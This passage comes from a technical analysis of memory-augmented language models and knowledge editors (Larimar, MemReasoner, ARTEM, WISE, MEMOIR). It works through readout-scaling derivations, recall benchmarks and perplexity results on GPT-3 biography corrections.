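A biography has about seven pairs on average, so Larimar's 3.1 seconds is a little under half a second per sentence, which would be fast enough for corrections during a conversation. GRACE would need about five seconds per sentence, which is still practical if an engineer makes a few corrections a day.

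### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of the biography experiment as of December 2026, and no later system is known to scale its readout by a constant. Scaling the readout would be easy to test again, since the test needs only Larimar, the biographies and one multiplication.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue for combining several kinds of memory in AI agents. They cite the experiment to support the general claim that explicit memory reduces hallucinations by making a model refer to stored facts. The experiment is weak support for that claim because Larimar did worse than GRACE until Kollias and colleagues changed how strongly the memory acted on the decoder. They also did not compare Larimar with the same model without a memory.

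The same IBM group, including all three researchers behind the biography experiment, used a different method in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, the 2025 paper on MemReasoner. MemReasoner uses the readout only to find the right text. It compares the final readout with the encodings of all the stored texts, picks the text with the closest encoding and gives the decoder that text's original encoding.

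This was meant to keep information about the order of the texts away from the decoder, which might otherwise overfit to it. The method also delivers an encoding at its full length, much as in the ideal case of the biography experiment, with no factor to choose. However, the program has to keep every encoding in a separate list, which grows with each stored text. MemReasoner's tests used synthetic reasoning tasks, some with long irrelevant text added, so they don't show whether the method would produce better biographies.

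## Why lengthening the recalled vector works, and when it should fail

Multiplying every readout by the same constant can help only if the readouts already point in the right direction. To check this, Kollias and colleagues measured the angle between each readout and the encoding that Larimar had written, as well as the lengths of both vectors. They averaged the results over the sentence pairs of each biography.

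| Query | Length of the readout | Average angle to the written encoding |
|---|---|---|
| The actual prompt | 3 to 4 times too short | Tiny fractions of 1° |
| An unrelated instruction, the same for every pair | About 10 times too short | Anywhere from 0° to 180° |

The unrelated instruction was "Try to come up with the next wikibio sentence." Kollias and colleagues used the first row to choose their scaling factor, but did not explain why the vectors align so closely or why the readouts shrink. Both results follow from Larimar's read and write equations. The derivation below is not in their paper.

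### One text in memory

Suppose the memory holds a single text with the encoding z. The write computes M = uz, where u is a column vector that depends on the addressing weights, so every row of M is a multiple of z. A read returns a weighted sum of these rows, which is also a multiple of z. A poor query, or random noise in the reading weights, can change the readout's length or reverse it, but can't turn it in any other direction.

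The length depends on the query. If q is the encoding of the prompt, then

readout = qM⁺M = q z⁺u⁺u z = q z⁺z = (q·z / |z|²) z,

because u⁺u = 1. Here q·z is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of q and z and adds the results, and |z| is the length of z. The readout is the projection of q onto z, meaning the multiple of z that lies closest to q. The prior memory affects u but cancels out of the result. If θ is the angle between q and z, the readout is too short by a factor of

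|z| / (|q| cos θ).

For example, let z = (3, 4), so that |z|² = 25.

| Query q | q·z | Readout | Compared with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the full text | 25 | (3, 4) | Identical |
| (1, 1) | 7 | (0.84, 1.12) | Same direction, 3.57 times too short |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−0.12, −0.16) | Opposite direction, 25 times too short |

Multiplying the second readout by 3.57 restores z exactly. Multiplying the third by any positive number only makes a wrong vector longer.

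The third row also suggests how the unrelated instruction could produce angles from 0° to 180°, even though the derivation requires each single angle to be either 0° or 180°. Kollias and colleagues plotted one average per biography, and a biography has about seven pairs. If two of seven readouts are reversed, the average is 2 × 180° / 7, or about 51°. If four are reversed, it is about 103°. Biographies with other numbers of pairs give other averages. If the directions were unrelated, the averages would instead cluster around 90°, because two random vectors of 768 numbers are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. A plot of the individual angles would settle whether averaging explains the range, since it should then show spikes at 0° and 180° and nothing between them.

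### Did the memory hold only one text?

The derivation applies only if the program cleared the memory before writing each pair. Kollias and colleagues do not say whether it did, but the basic write operation that Das and colleagues describe replaces the whole memory each time. Kollias and colleagues also call the written matrix "low-rank", which fits a memory whose rows are all multiples of one vector. If the program had kept every pair, the stored texts would have outnumbered the memory's 512 rows after about 73 biographies.

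The near-perfect alignment is the best evidence that the readouts came from the basic equations and a single text, because readouts from several texts would have been mixtures. Das and colleagues' other addressing rules can avoid such mixtures, but with the original prompt they return the encoding at its full length, and these readouts had the right direction but the wrong length.

### Other possible causes of the shrinkage

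If q and z were equally long, the angle between them would have to be 71° to 76° to make the readouts 3 to 4 times too short. That is surprisingly wide, since the text that Kollias and colleagues wrote to memory includes the whole prompt. Perhaps the prompt encodings are also shorter, but the paper does not give their lengths.

The recalled vector may also be too short because the seven-step approximation of the pseudo-inverse that Pham and colleagues use starts from a small guess. With one text in memory, each guess is a fraction of the true pseudo-inverse, and each step squares the fraction still missing. If the first guess is 0.28% of the right size, seven steps bring it to only about 30%, and the recalled vector would be 3.3 times too short even for a perfect query.

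Such an error would shorten every readout from a given memory equally, so it can't explain why readouts from the unrelated instruction were about a third as long as those from the actual prompts. It may still account for part of the shrinkage in both cases. An engineer could check by querying the memory with the full text that was written to it, which should return the encoding at full length if the arithmetic is accurate.

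### Why the decoder needs the right length

During training, the query is the full stored text. Pham and colleagues prove that the readout then equals the encoding if the encodings and the writing weights in the episode are linearly independent. The decoder therefore learns to work with full-length vectors. Nelson and colleagues similarly expect Larimar to handle long texts as long as the readout resembles the decoder's training inputs.

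Shortening the readout can reduce its influence by a much larger factor than its length. Each layer's key and value for the memory are proportional to the readout, so a shorter readout changes how much attention the memory gets and also shrinks the value which that attention multiplies. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the attention scores. Suppose that, in one layer, the memory at full length has a score of 4 and each of ten prompt tokens has a score of 1.

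| Readout | Attention to the memory | Attention to the prompt | Memory's contribution (weight × length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 67% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 3.57 times too short | 10% | 90% | 0.03 |
| The short readout multiplied by 7 | 99% | 1% | 1.94 |

In this example, shortening the vector by a factor of 3.57 makes its contribution more than 20 times smaller. The decoder then mostly continues the false prompt, as the unscaled Larimar did when it wrote that Reynolds went to Eton. The scores here are invented, and in a real model they differ between layers and tokens. Where the memory's score is negative, a longer vector gets less attention.

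The last row shows why large factors can hurt. The memory's contribution is almost three times what it would be at full length, and the decoder barely attends to the prompt. Because the encoding covers both the prompt and the correct sentence, the decoder needs the prompt to distinguish the sentence already written from the one to write next. Without using the prompt, it might well repeat it.

The scores from the biography experiment fit this account. If the readouts are 3 to 4 times too short, a factor of 2 leaves them 1.5 to 2 times too short, and a factor of 6 makes them 1.5 to 2 times too long. ROUGE-L was nearly the same at the two factors, at 0.62 and 0.64. Kollias and colleagues also found that the encodings of the generated sentences were closest to those of the correct sentences, in both distance and angle, at factors around 3 and 4.

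Kollias and colleagues' experiment with partial input should show the same effect, because adding words from the correct sentence to the query moves q towards z, which should lengthen the readout without any scaling. Jaccard similarity did rise, but they do not report the lengths of these readouts, so the supplied words alone may explain the rise.

### A separate factor for each query

Each sentence needs its own factor, |z| / (|q| cos θ). If one sentence needs 3 and another needs 5, a common factor of 4 makes the first readout a third too long and the second a fifth too short. The measured factors of 3 to 4 are averages over whole biographies, so the factors for single sentences probably vary more. Since the directions are already right, correcting every length would reproduce the ideal case and close the remaining gap in ROUGE-L.

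A program can't find the right length in the memory matrix, because the basic write discards it. Suppose the prior memory has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Writing (3, 4) produces a memory with the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Writing (6, 8) or (−3, −4) produces the same memory, because the addressing weights scale with the encoding and the pseudo-inverse divides that scale out.

The program would therefore have to save the length of each encoding separately, one number per text. It could then stretch the readout to that length for any prompt. It still could not detect a reversed readout, but the actual prompts seem not to have produced any. One reversal among seven pairs would have raised a biography's average angle to about 26°, and the measured averages were far below 1°. A simpler version would stretch every readout to the typical length of an encoding. Kollias and colleagues tested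 neither version.

When a prompt is unrelated to the stored text, stretching the readout to full length would give an irrelevant fact the same strength as a relevant one. The readout for the unrelated instruction was about 10 times too short, so a fixed factor of 4 leaves it at about 40% of full length. The fixed factor is still risky, because even with no scaling, Larimar without its scope detector gave wrong answers to most unrelated prompts on CounterFact. The biography experiment had no unrelated prompts, so it did not measure this harm.

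### Two texts in memory

With two texts in memory, the basic read returns the point closest to q in the plane that contains both encodings. Let z₁ = (3, 4, 0), z₂ = (0, 0, 5) and q = (1, 1, 2). These two encodings are at right angles, so the projections simply add up:

readout = (7/25) z₁ + (10/25) z₂ = (0.84, 1.12, 2).

The part from z₁ must be multiplied by 3.57, and the part from z₂ by 2.5. Multiplying the whole readout by 3.57 gives (3, 4, 7.14), which contains all of the first text and nearly one and a half times the second. Scaling can't change the proportions of this mixture, so no multiplier can turn it into either text.

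The mixture matters less if the prompt has little in common with the other text. With q = (1, 1, 0.2), the same factor gives (3, 4, 0.71), which is only 8° from z₁. But sentences from one biography share a name, a period and a style, so their encodings are probably harder to separate than this.

The basic write stores only the plane containing the two encodings, not the encodings themselves, so a cleverer way of reading the matrix would not solve the problem. For example, writing (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, −5) would produce the same memory as writing z₁ and z₂. To rescale correctly, the program would need to identify the text the prompt concerns and have its encoding. But a program that had the encoding could give it directly to the decoder, without a scaling factor.

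### How quickly a shared memory should fail

The measured lengths allow a rough estimate of the interference from other texts. Suppose that all encodings are equally long and at right angles to one another, and that a prompt picks up 1/3.5 of its own text's encoding and 1/10 of every other one, as the unrelated instruction did. The unwanted parts from n other texts then add up to a vector √n/10 times as long as one encoding.

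| Other texts in memory | Angle between the readout and the right encoding | Factor that restores the full length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 3.5 |
| 1 | 19° | 3.3 |
| 4 | 35° | 2.9 |
| 8 | 45° | 2.5 |
| 32 | 63° | 1.6 |

With only eight other texts in the memory, the interference is about as strong as the signal, even though the memory has 512 rows. A fixed factor should therefore help less as more texts share the memory, and the best factor should fall. Keeping the factor at 4 would also make the mixture too long. For sentences about the same person, the decline would probably be faster than in the table.

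Image experiments support the prediction. *Learning Attractor Dynamics for Generative Memory* treats interference from other stored patterns as a central problem of recall and uses repeated reads to reduce it. Pham and colleagues also read repeatedly, using each output as the next query. They stored handwritten characters in a memory with 32 rows, hid a 12-by-12-pixel block of each 28-by-28 image, and used the damaged images as queries. When the memory held 4 characters, the model restored 57% of characters with at most 1% of the pixels wrong after 20 reads. This fell to 40% with 8 characters and 19% with 16, well before the memory ran out of rows. A prompt resembles such a damaged image because it also lacks part of the stored item.

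Larimar's recall of rephrased questions with the pseudo-inverse rule was also lower with 200 stored facts than with one, but that test computed the weights from a fixed reference memory, so it does not directly test the basic read. Das and colleagues' near-perfect recall of 512 facts is consistent with the prediction because they used the original prompts as addresses, and the memory then returns each encoding unmixed and at full length. Addressing that returns a single stored row does the same. In these cases, multiplying the correct readout by 4 would make it four times too long.

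A direct test would repeat the biography experiment with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 pairs in memory at once, including some runs in which all the pairs come from one biography. For every query, it would measure the angle between the recalled vector and the correct encoding, then scale the vector by factors from 1 to 7. It would also find the best possible factor for each query, to separate errors in length from errors in direction. At Larimar's reported speed, testing one factor on all 238 biographies takes about 12 minutes. If the best ROUGE-L stayed near 0.72 with eight pairs in memory, either the recalled vectors mix less than the projection implies or the decoder can recover the right sentence from a mixture.

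## Recall tests: finding a record and reproducing it

A memory system can retrieve the wrong record, or it can retrieve the right record and still write the wrong text from it. If a wrong record never produces the right answer by luck,

P(right answer) = P(right record) × P(right text, given the right record).

The biography experiment measured only how well the model reproduced a record, since the memory apparently held one text at a time. Nelson and colleagues tested both finding and reproducing a record by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking Larimar-1.3B to complete it, without training the model further for these tests.

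### One row for each sentence

Larimar's standard read mixes the stored texts. Nelson and colleagues avoided this by giving each distinct sentence its own row in the memory matrix, and added a second table of keys for finding the right row.

1. The program encodes the opening words of each sentence and puts the result in a row of the key table.
2. It encodes the whole sentence and writes that encoding to the same row of the memory matrix.
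3. To read, it encodes the opening words of the prompt and finds the nearest key.
4. It returns the matching row of the memory matrix.

The chosen row has an addressing weight of 1 and every other row has a weight of 0, so the readout is the stored encoding at full length and needs no scaling.

Suppose the text contains "The pass key is 9054" and the prompt is "The pass key is". Both start with the same four words, so their keys are identical and the distance between them is zero. The search can fail only if another sentence also starts with those words.

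This kind of memory grows with the text, like GRACE's codebook. Nelson and colleagues kept it in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processor, where space is scarcer.

### Passkeys in 1.2 million tokens

The passkey test hides a random number among repeated filler sentences such as "The grass is green" and "The sky is blue". Nelson and colleagues tried 100 numbers of each length in a text of 1.2 million tokens. The table's last column gives the per-digit accuracy that would produce each result if errors were independent.

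| Digits in the passkey | Recall | Accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 86% | 96% |
| 5 | 87% | 97% |
| 6 | 79% | 96% |
| 7 | 59% | 93% |
| 8 | 50% | 92% |

The length of the text hardly matters here, because it contains only about a dozen different sentences. Every repeat of "The sky is blue" has the same key and encoding, so it goes to the same row, and the memory holds the same few records whether the filler runs to a thousand tokens or a million. Nelson and colleagues point this out, and add that length would matter if the number of distinct sentences grew with it. The result therefore doesn't show that Larimar can search a million tokens of varied text.

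The number of digits affects recall but not the search, so Nelson and colleagues attribute the failures to reconstruction. But the test can't show whether the encoder left digits out of the vector or the decoder failed to recover them.

The size of the vector is probably not the limit. An eight-digit number carries about 26 bits of information. Kuratov and colleagues optimized single vectors for Pythia-160M, a small model whose vectors, like Larimar's encodings, have 768 numbers. One such vector held up to 65 tokens of randomly chosen words, or about 500 bits.

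They measured this with teacher forcing. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and accuracy was 99.0% with teacher forcing but 0.2% in free generation. The few errors under teacher forcing were nearly always in the first two tokens, and in free generation everything after them went wrong. But a stricter method, which lengthens the text one token at a time and accepts only perfect reconstructions, fitted an average of 430 tokens into one vector for Pythia-1.4B. Vectors that allow perfect reconstruction therefore exist, but Larimar's encoder apparently doesn't find them.

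### Needles, with and without prefix keys

The needle test hides a sentence in varied text, about 137,000 tokens of essays by Paul Graham. The sentence is either "The magic number is" followed by a random number, or a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Nelson and colleagues compared keys made from the first four words of each sentence with keys made from the whole sentence.

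| | 3-digit number | 4-digit number | San Francisco sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall with four-word keys | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Recall with whole-sentence keys | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.0 |
| Estimated share of searches that succeed with whole-sentence keys | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.0 |

The last row is an estimate from the formula at the start of the section. The search should always succeed with four-word keys, so the top row measures reproduction alone. Dividing the middle row by the top row gives the search's success rate.

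Whole-sentence keys fail because the prompt lacks the end of the sentence. The prompt's encoding can then be closer to that of an unrelated sentence from the essays than to the correct key, especially when the missing end is long. The prompt for the San Francisco sentence leaves out twelve words.

Once Larimar had the right record, it reproduced those twelve words perfectly but got more than a third of the four-digit numbers wrong. The decoder can use context to help predict the next word in ordinary prose, but not the digits of a random number. *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a 2026 review of memory compression, describes the same pattern in other systems that compress text into a few vectors. They lose almost nothing from redundant prose, but their exact recall falls sharply as the space shrinks. Larimar's perfect score comes from a single sentence, however.

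### Names and dates in biographies

Both kinds of failure would affect a memory that held all 238 biographies. Most biography sentences are closer in length to the San Francisco sentence than to "The magic number is 4821", so searches using whole-sentence keys would often return the wrong record.

Four-word keys have a different problem, because many biographies contain a sentence that begins "He was born in". These sentences would all have the same key and share one row, which would store the average of their encodings, so a prompt about Reynolds would return a mixture of several men's birthplaces. Adding the subject's name to the key would help. But a question such as "Where was Reynolds born?" still doesn't begin like the stored sentence, whereas the prompts in the needle test always repeat its opening words exactly.

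Reproduction should be easier for years than for random four-digit numbers. If the decoder's weights already place Reynolds in the nineteenth century, it needs little information from the memory to produce the first two digits of 1828. House numbers and rare surnames are harder to predict. If a biography contained five such details and the decoder reproduced each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right in 47% of biographies.

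Newer systems that compress text lose similar details. In *SARA* (2025), a decoder reconstructing text from vectors produced "1900s" instead of 1903 and "over 3,000 years" instead of 3,400. It usually omitted details it couldn't recover rather than inventing them. In tests of *LatentPress* (2026), by contrast, some answers had the right form but the wrong fact.

Heavy compression makes a model more likely to lose surprising details than expected ones. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to compress its context and inserted facts into the text. At one vector for every eight tokens, the model recalled 50.7% of inserted words that fitted the topic of the surrounding text and 35.8% of those that didn't. At one vector for every four tokens, it recalled 89.8% and 89.6%. A biography's most distinctive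 facts may therefore be the first lost when the text is heavily compressed.

*When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough* (2026) reports generated vectors that were close to the correct ones but still decoded to plausible wrong words, so a readout that points in nearly the right direction may still produce the wrong word. The near-perfect angles in the biography experiment are therefore weak evidence of how accurately Larimar could write the text.

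### MemReasoner: connecting several facts

Answering some questions requires combining two records. Suppose one stored sentence states that Reynolds moved into Marshall Hall's old house, and another gives that house's address. A single read of the memory for "Where did Reynolds live?" may find only the sentence about the move. MemReasoner, from *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, reads the memory repeatedly to follow such links.

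It first passes the sentence encodings through a GRU, a small network that processes a sequence step by step, so that each encoding also reflects its position in the text. It writes these ordered encodings to memory and reads with the encoding of the question. It then updates the query:

new query = old query + α × readout.

The program reads again with the new query. It can repeat this until the readout stops changing or it reaches a set limit. In the example, adding the readout about Hall's house to the query should make the next read find the address.

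The IBM researchers trained with α = 1 but tested with α = 8, an idea they took from the readout scaling in the biography experiment. Here, though, the scaled readout changes only the next search, and the decoder receives a stored encoding instead. In one comparison on two-fact questions with about 1,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 46% with α = 1 and 73% with α = 4 or 8.

The researchers trained MemReasoner on short synthetic stories about people moving between rooms and carrying objects. BABILong, the test set, hides such stories in up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated book text. In some versions, the researchers also told the model which sentences contained the needed facts, for either 1% or all of the training examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

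| System | One fact, up to 8,000 tokens | One fact, 16,000 or more | Two facts, up to 8,000 tokens | Two facts, 16,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larimar, fine-tuned | 44.8 | 14.3 | 31.0 | 20.3 |
| MemReasoner | 91.6 | 89.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| MemReasoner, facts marked in 1% of examples | not tested | not tested | 46.6 | 27.8 |
| MemReasoner, facts marked in all examples | 94.4 | 93.0 | 74.2 | 59.5 |

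MemReasoner does far better than Larimar on one-fact questions, but repeated reading can't be the reason, because the researchers switched it off for that task. Part of the gain comes from an extra filtering step, which keeps the 125 sentences nearest to the first readout and searches them again. Without this step, the one-fact averages are 77.2% and 62.8%.

On two-fact questions, repeated reading helped MemReasoner only when it had some examples with the right sentences marked. Without them, it scored slightly lower than Larimar. A second synthetic task, tracing which variables share a value, gave a similar result. When one variable was defined through another, MemReasoner scored 28.1% without marked examples and above 90% with 1% of examples marked, while Larimar scored almost zero.

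The decoder has little to reproduce in these tasks, because the stories have only six rooms and the answer to "Where is the apple?" carries less than 3 bits. When the researchers replaced the rooms with places absent from training, MemReasoner answered 98.6% of one-fact questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for the fine-tuned Larimar. This is better evidence that MemReasoner can reproduce a new word, but a biography would require many new words in each answer.

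### Keeping the words

Storing every token also avoids reconstruction errors. *EpMAN* (Chaudhury, Das and colleagues, 2025) divides a long text into chunks and stores each chunk's key-value cache. For each query, a separate retrieval model scores the chunks, and the decoder gives more weight to those with high scores. In needle tests with Graham's essays, the system recalled 98% to 100% of the hidden facts at lengths from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Storing the whole cache takes far more space than storing one vector per sentence, as Larimar does.

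*ARTEM* (Tan, Subagdja and Tan, 2026) instead gives the model its recalled records as text. It uses a language model to extract the date, place, people and main action from each chapter of a book. A separate network, STEM, stores the events and searches them for matches to a question. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then writes the answer from the matching events. This model can copy a date from its prompt rather than decode a vector, but any detail that the extraction step missed is lost.

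STEM decides what counts as a match with a threshold called vigilance. It represents the time as one number between 0 and 1, and the place, people and action as vectors of 384 numbers in the same range. For each part of the event that the question mentions, it computes

match = Σ min(query number, stored number) / Σ query number.

For example, suppose the query is (0.5, 1, 0.5) and the stored vector is (0.5, 0.9, 0.8). The smaller values at each position add up to 1.9 and the query's values add up to 2, so the match is 1.9/2 = 0.95. ARTEM would reject this event because its minimum match, called vigilance, is 1.0 for time, 0.99 for places and people, and 0.98 for actions. If it rejects every event, the model can answer that there is no record. Vigilance therefore acts as a scope detector, much like the radius in GRACE.

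### The Episodic Memory Benchmark

Tan and colleagues tested ARTEM on the benchmark that Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025) introduced in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*. Huet and colleagues combined dates, places, people and actions into invented events and had a language model write a chapter about each. Automatic checks confirmed that each chapter contained the chosen details word for word. The main book has 200 chapters and 102,870 tokens.

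A question gives some details of an event and asks for others, such as every date on which a certain person appeared at a certain place. Some questions match no event in the book, so the only right answer is that there is none. These test for confabulation, which means describing an event that never happened.

The scores are F1 values, but with a lenient form of precision:

precision = correct items / min(items given, items in the true answer).

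If the true answer has two dates and a model lists ten, including both, its precision is 2/2, or 1, so the eight false dates do not lower it. Therefore, only the questions without a match reliably penalize invention. The other systems in the table are 2024 models that had the whole book in the prompt, retrieved passages from it, or were fine-tuned on it.

| System | No matching event | 1 | 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 or more |
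|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM alone | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ARTEM | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, whole book in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved passages | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini, whole book in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

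### Confabulation against recall

A system that always answered "no such event" would score 1.00 in the first column and 0 in the others. OpenAI's o1-mini came close to this. The fine-tuned model failed in the opposite way. Its training questions each had exactly one matching event, so it never learned to answer that there was none.

The vigilance threshold determines where a system falls between these extremes. A higher threshold rejects more events that don't fit the question, but also more true events described in different words. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that ARTEM is very sensitive to this setting, especially when only one event matches. Thresholds of 0.98 and above may work here because the questions reuse the wording of the events. A user who asks when Reynolds "qualified as a doctor" might get no answer if the stored event is that he "graduated M.B.". In a biography, leaving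 out the date would usually do less harm than giving a false one.

ARTEM's advantage comes almost entirely from the questions without a match. On the others, it averages 0.59, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o with the whole book in its prompt. Tan and colleagues nevertheless rank ARTEM above GPT-4o on simple recall, 0.709 to 0.670. GPT-4o's score is the average of the five columns, while ARTEM's is the average over all questions, which favours a system that does well on the many questions without a match. Averaged by column, ARTEM scores about 0.65, although its columns also include some harder questions about the order of events.

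ARTEM's claimed lead over GPT-4o on chronological questions, 0.585 to 0.204, is doubtful for a similar reason. ARTEM's score is an ordinary F1, which gives partial credit. GPT-4o's score matches an average of Huet and colleagues' stricter results, which count only exact answers and also check their order.

ARTEM also answered fewer questions than STEM, 548 to STEM's 600. Tan and colleagues say they dropped 50 that exceeded a length limit and two that failed during extraction. But their tables list 90 two-event questions for ARTEM and only 82 for STEM, which is impossible if ARTEM's questions are a subset of STEM's. The two systems' results may therefore come from different sets of questions.

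Recall can improve without more confabulation. In *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2025) tested a memory that tracks each person's roles, places and dates across chapters and gives GPT-4o short text summaries. It scored 0.978 on questions without a match, 0.834 on those with six or more, and 0.850 overall. The evaluation used all 686 questions and a stronger model than ARTEM's, so the two systems aren't directly comparable. But GPT-4o with the whole book in its prompt scored only 0.629 in the same tests, so a stronger model alone does not explain the result.

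## WISE and MEMOIR on the same biographies

WISE (2024) and MEMOIR (2025) store corrections in an extra weight matrix beside one feed-forward layer, so each correction can use far more parameters than GRACE's single vector. Separate groups developed the two editors and tested them on the GPT-3 biographies with decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both groups report much lower perplexities than GRACE's, but GRACE's worst scores may come from the test program rather than the design of GRACE itself.

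### WISE: one side matrix for all edits

A feed-forward network has two matrices. The first turns a token's vector into a longer list of activations, a, and the second, W, turns a into the layer's output. WISE copies W and edits only the copy, W′. In the WISE paper, Wang and colleagues placed W′ about five sixths of the way up a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, increasing the number of parameters by 0.64%.

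For each prompt, a router computes the distance between the outputs of the two matrices:

score = | a(W′ − W) |.

If the score is above a threshold, the layer uses W′, and otherwise it uses W. The threshold is the lowest score that any edited prompt had during editing. Training makes the correction more probable. It also pushes the scores of edited prompts above 20, the scores of unrelated text below 5, and the two at least 10 apart.

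Suppose W′ differs from W only in the row that multiplies the first activation, where the difference is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. A prompt whose first activation is 5 scores 25, so the layer uses W′, while a prompt whose first activation is 0.2 scores 1, so the layer uses W.

The router detects that a prompt concerns some edit, but not which one, so W′ alone has to produce the right sentence for every edited prompt. New edits can therefore damage old ones. WISE reduces this damage by dividing the edits into two shards. Each shard has its own copy of W and may change only a random 20% of its entries, so only about 4% of entries can be changed by both shards.

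WISE then merges the copies. It discards the smallest changes, picks a sign for each entry, and averages the changes with that sign. If one shard raised an entry by 0.6 and the other lowered it by 0.2, the merged matrix keeps the rise of 0.6. A little overlap between shards helped. On ZsRE questions with five shards, reliability was 0.73 with overlapping entries and 0.64 with none. But sharding doesn't separate edits within the same shard, so with 600 edits, 300 train the same fifth of a matrix.

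### MEMOIR: a combination of columns for each edit

MEMOIR leaves the original matrix W₀ in use for every prompt and adds the output of a second matrix, W_m, which starts with every entry at zero:

output = W₀a + W_m(m ⊙ a).

Here m is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each activation multiplies one column of W_m, so a zero in the mask switches that column off and prevents training from changing it.

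The program computes the mask from the prompt:

1. It averages the activations over the prompt's tokens and subtracts their usual level, measured on 100 unrelated prompts.
2. It finds the largest values, 4,096 out of 14,336 in Llama 3.
3. It moves their positions according to a fixed random shuffle and puts ones in the new positions.

Similar prompts have similar largest values, so they get similar masks. The shuffle moves the edits away from the columns with the strongest activations, where a small change strongly affects many prompts. In the MEMOIR paper, Wang and colleagues tested the shuffle on ZsRE with 1,000 edits to Llama 3. Reliability was 0.94 with the shuffle and 0.87 without it.

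Each edit gets its own combination of columns, but edits can share individual columns. Each mask uses 29% of the columns, so at least two of any four masks must overlap, and two random masks have 29% of their columns in common on average.

MEMOIR saves the mask of every edit. For a new prompt, it finds the saved mask with the most ones in the same places as the prompt's mask. If at least 40% of the ones match, safely above the 29% expected by chance, it applies the saved mask. Otherwise it leaves W_m out.

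Suppose there are six activations and each mask has two ones. An edited prompt has its largest activations in positions 2 and 4, which the shuffle sends to columns 5 and 1. A rephrasing of that prompt has its largest activations in positions 2 and 3, which go to columns 5 and 6. Half of the columns match, so the program recognizes the edit and uses columns 1 and 5, which hold the correction from training. On ZsRE, this recognition step raised generalization from 0.77 to 0.85 and locality from 0.68 to 1.00.

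The list of saved masks grows with every edit, much like GRACE's codebook, but each mask takes up only 14,336 bits, or about 1.8 kilobytes.

### Perplexity after 1 to 600 edits

The biography test for these models uses 600 of the original 1,392 edits. The WISE group dropped edits longer than 254 tokens because the longest ones did not fit on their processors, then set aside 306 of the remaining 906 for an editor that needs training examples. Because each prompt contains all of GPT-3's text up to the error, the length limit probably removed many errors that came late in long biographies.

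The table gives the MEMOIR paper's perplexity figures for the corrected sentences, measured with teacher forcing. Llama 3 refers to the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

| Editor | Llama 3, 1 edit | 10 | 100 | 600 | Mistral 7B, 1 edit | 10 | 100 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.52 | 20.2 | 126,000 | 40,700 | 2.04 | 3.45 | 104 | 241 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.58 | 3.12 | 5.97 | 8,490 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 2.87 | 170 |
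| GRACE | 1.05 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 77.3 | 1.39 | 5.97 | 9.53 | 9.57 |
| WISE | 49.3 | 1.46 | 2.10 | 3.20 | 1.40 | 2.56 | 1.31 | 5.21 |
| MEMOIR | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.22 |

MEMOIR has the lowest perplexity in every column. MEMOIR and GRACE both have a locality of 1.00 throughout, while WISE's ranges from 0.93 to 1.00. AlphaEdit does well up to 100 edits and then breaks down, with a locality of 0.05 on Llama 3 after 600 edits.

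WISE's perplexity is unexpectedly higher after one edit (49.3) than after ten (1.46). The figures for small numbers of edits are averages over many separate runs. If the researchers averaged the perplexities themselves, one run with a perplexity of about 29,000 among 600 runs near 1.4 could produce the 49.3. ROME's results show that failed edits can reach such values. A few failed edits can therefore raise the mean far above the perplexity of a typical edit.

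The Mistral figures for GRACE and WISE come from the WISE paper, while those for Llama 3 come from runs done for the MEMOIR paper. This difference matters in explaining GRACE's sudden failure on Llama 3.

### What these perplexities mean for one sentence

If a 25-token sentence has perplexity P, the model gives the exact sentence a probability of P⁻²⁵.

| Perplexity | Result with this average on Llama 3 | Probability of the exact sentence | Most tokens that can have a probability of ½ or less |
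|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | GRACE, 1 edit | 0.30 | 1 |
| 1.25 | MEMOIR, 600 edits | 0.004 | 8 |
| 3.20 | WISE, 600 edits | 0.0000000000002 | 25 |

At a perplexity of 1.25, a model that picks each token at random according to its probability would therefore write the sentence correctly about once in 265 attempts. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, may do far better. For example, if every correct token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25, but greedy decoding reproduces the sentence every time because each correct token is the most probable one.

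But the average can also hide a wrong birthplace, as in the earlier Romsey example. With 24 tokens at a probability of 1 and the town's name at 0.004, the perplexity is still only 1.25, but greedy decoding will name the wrong town. For a sentence of this length, perplexity guarantees a correct greedy output only below 1.028, where every token must have a probability above ½.

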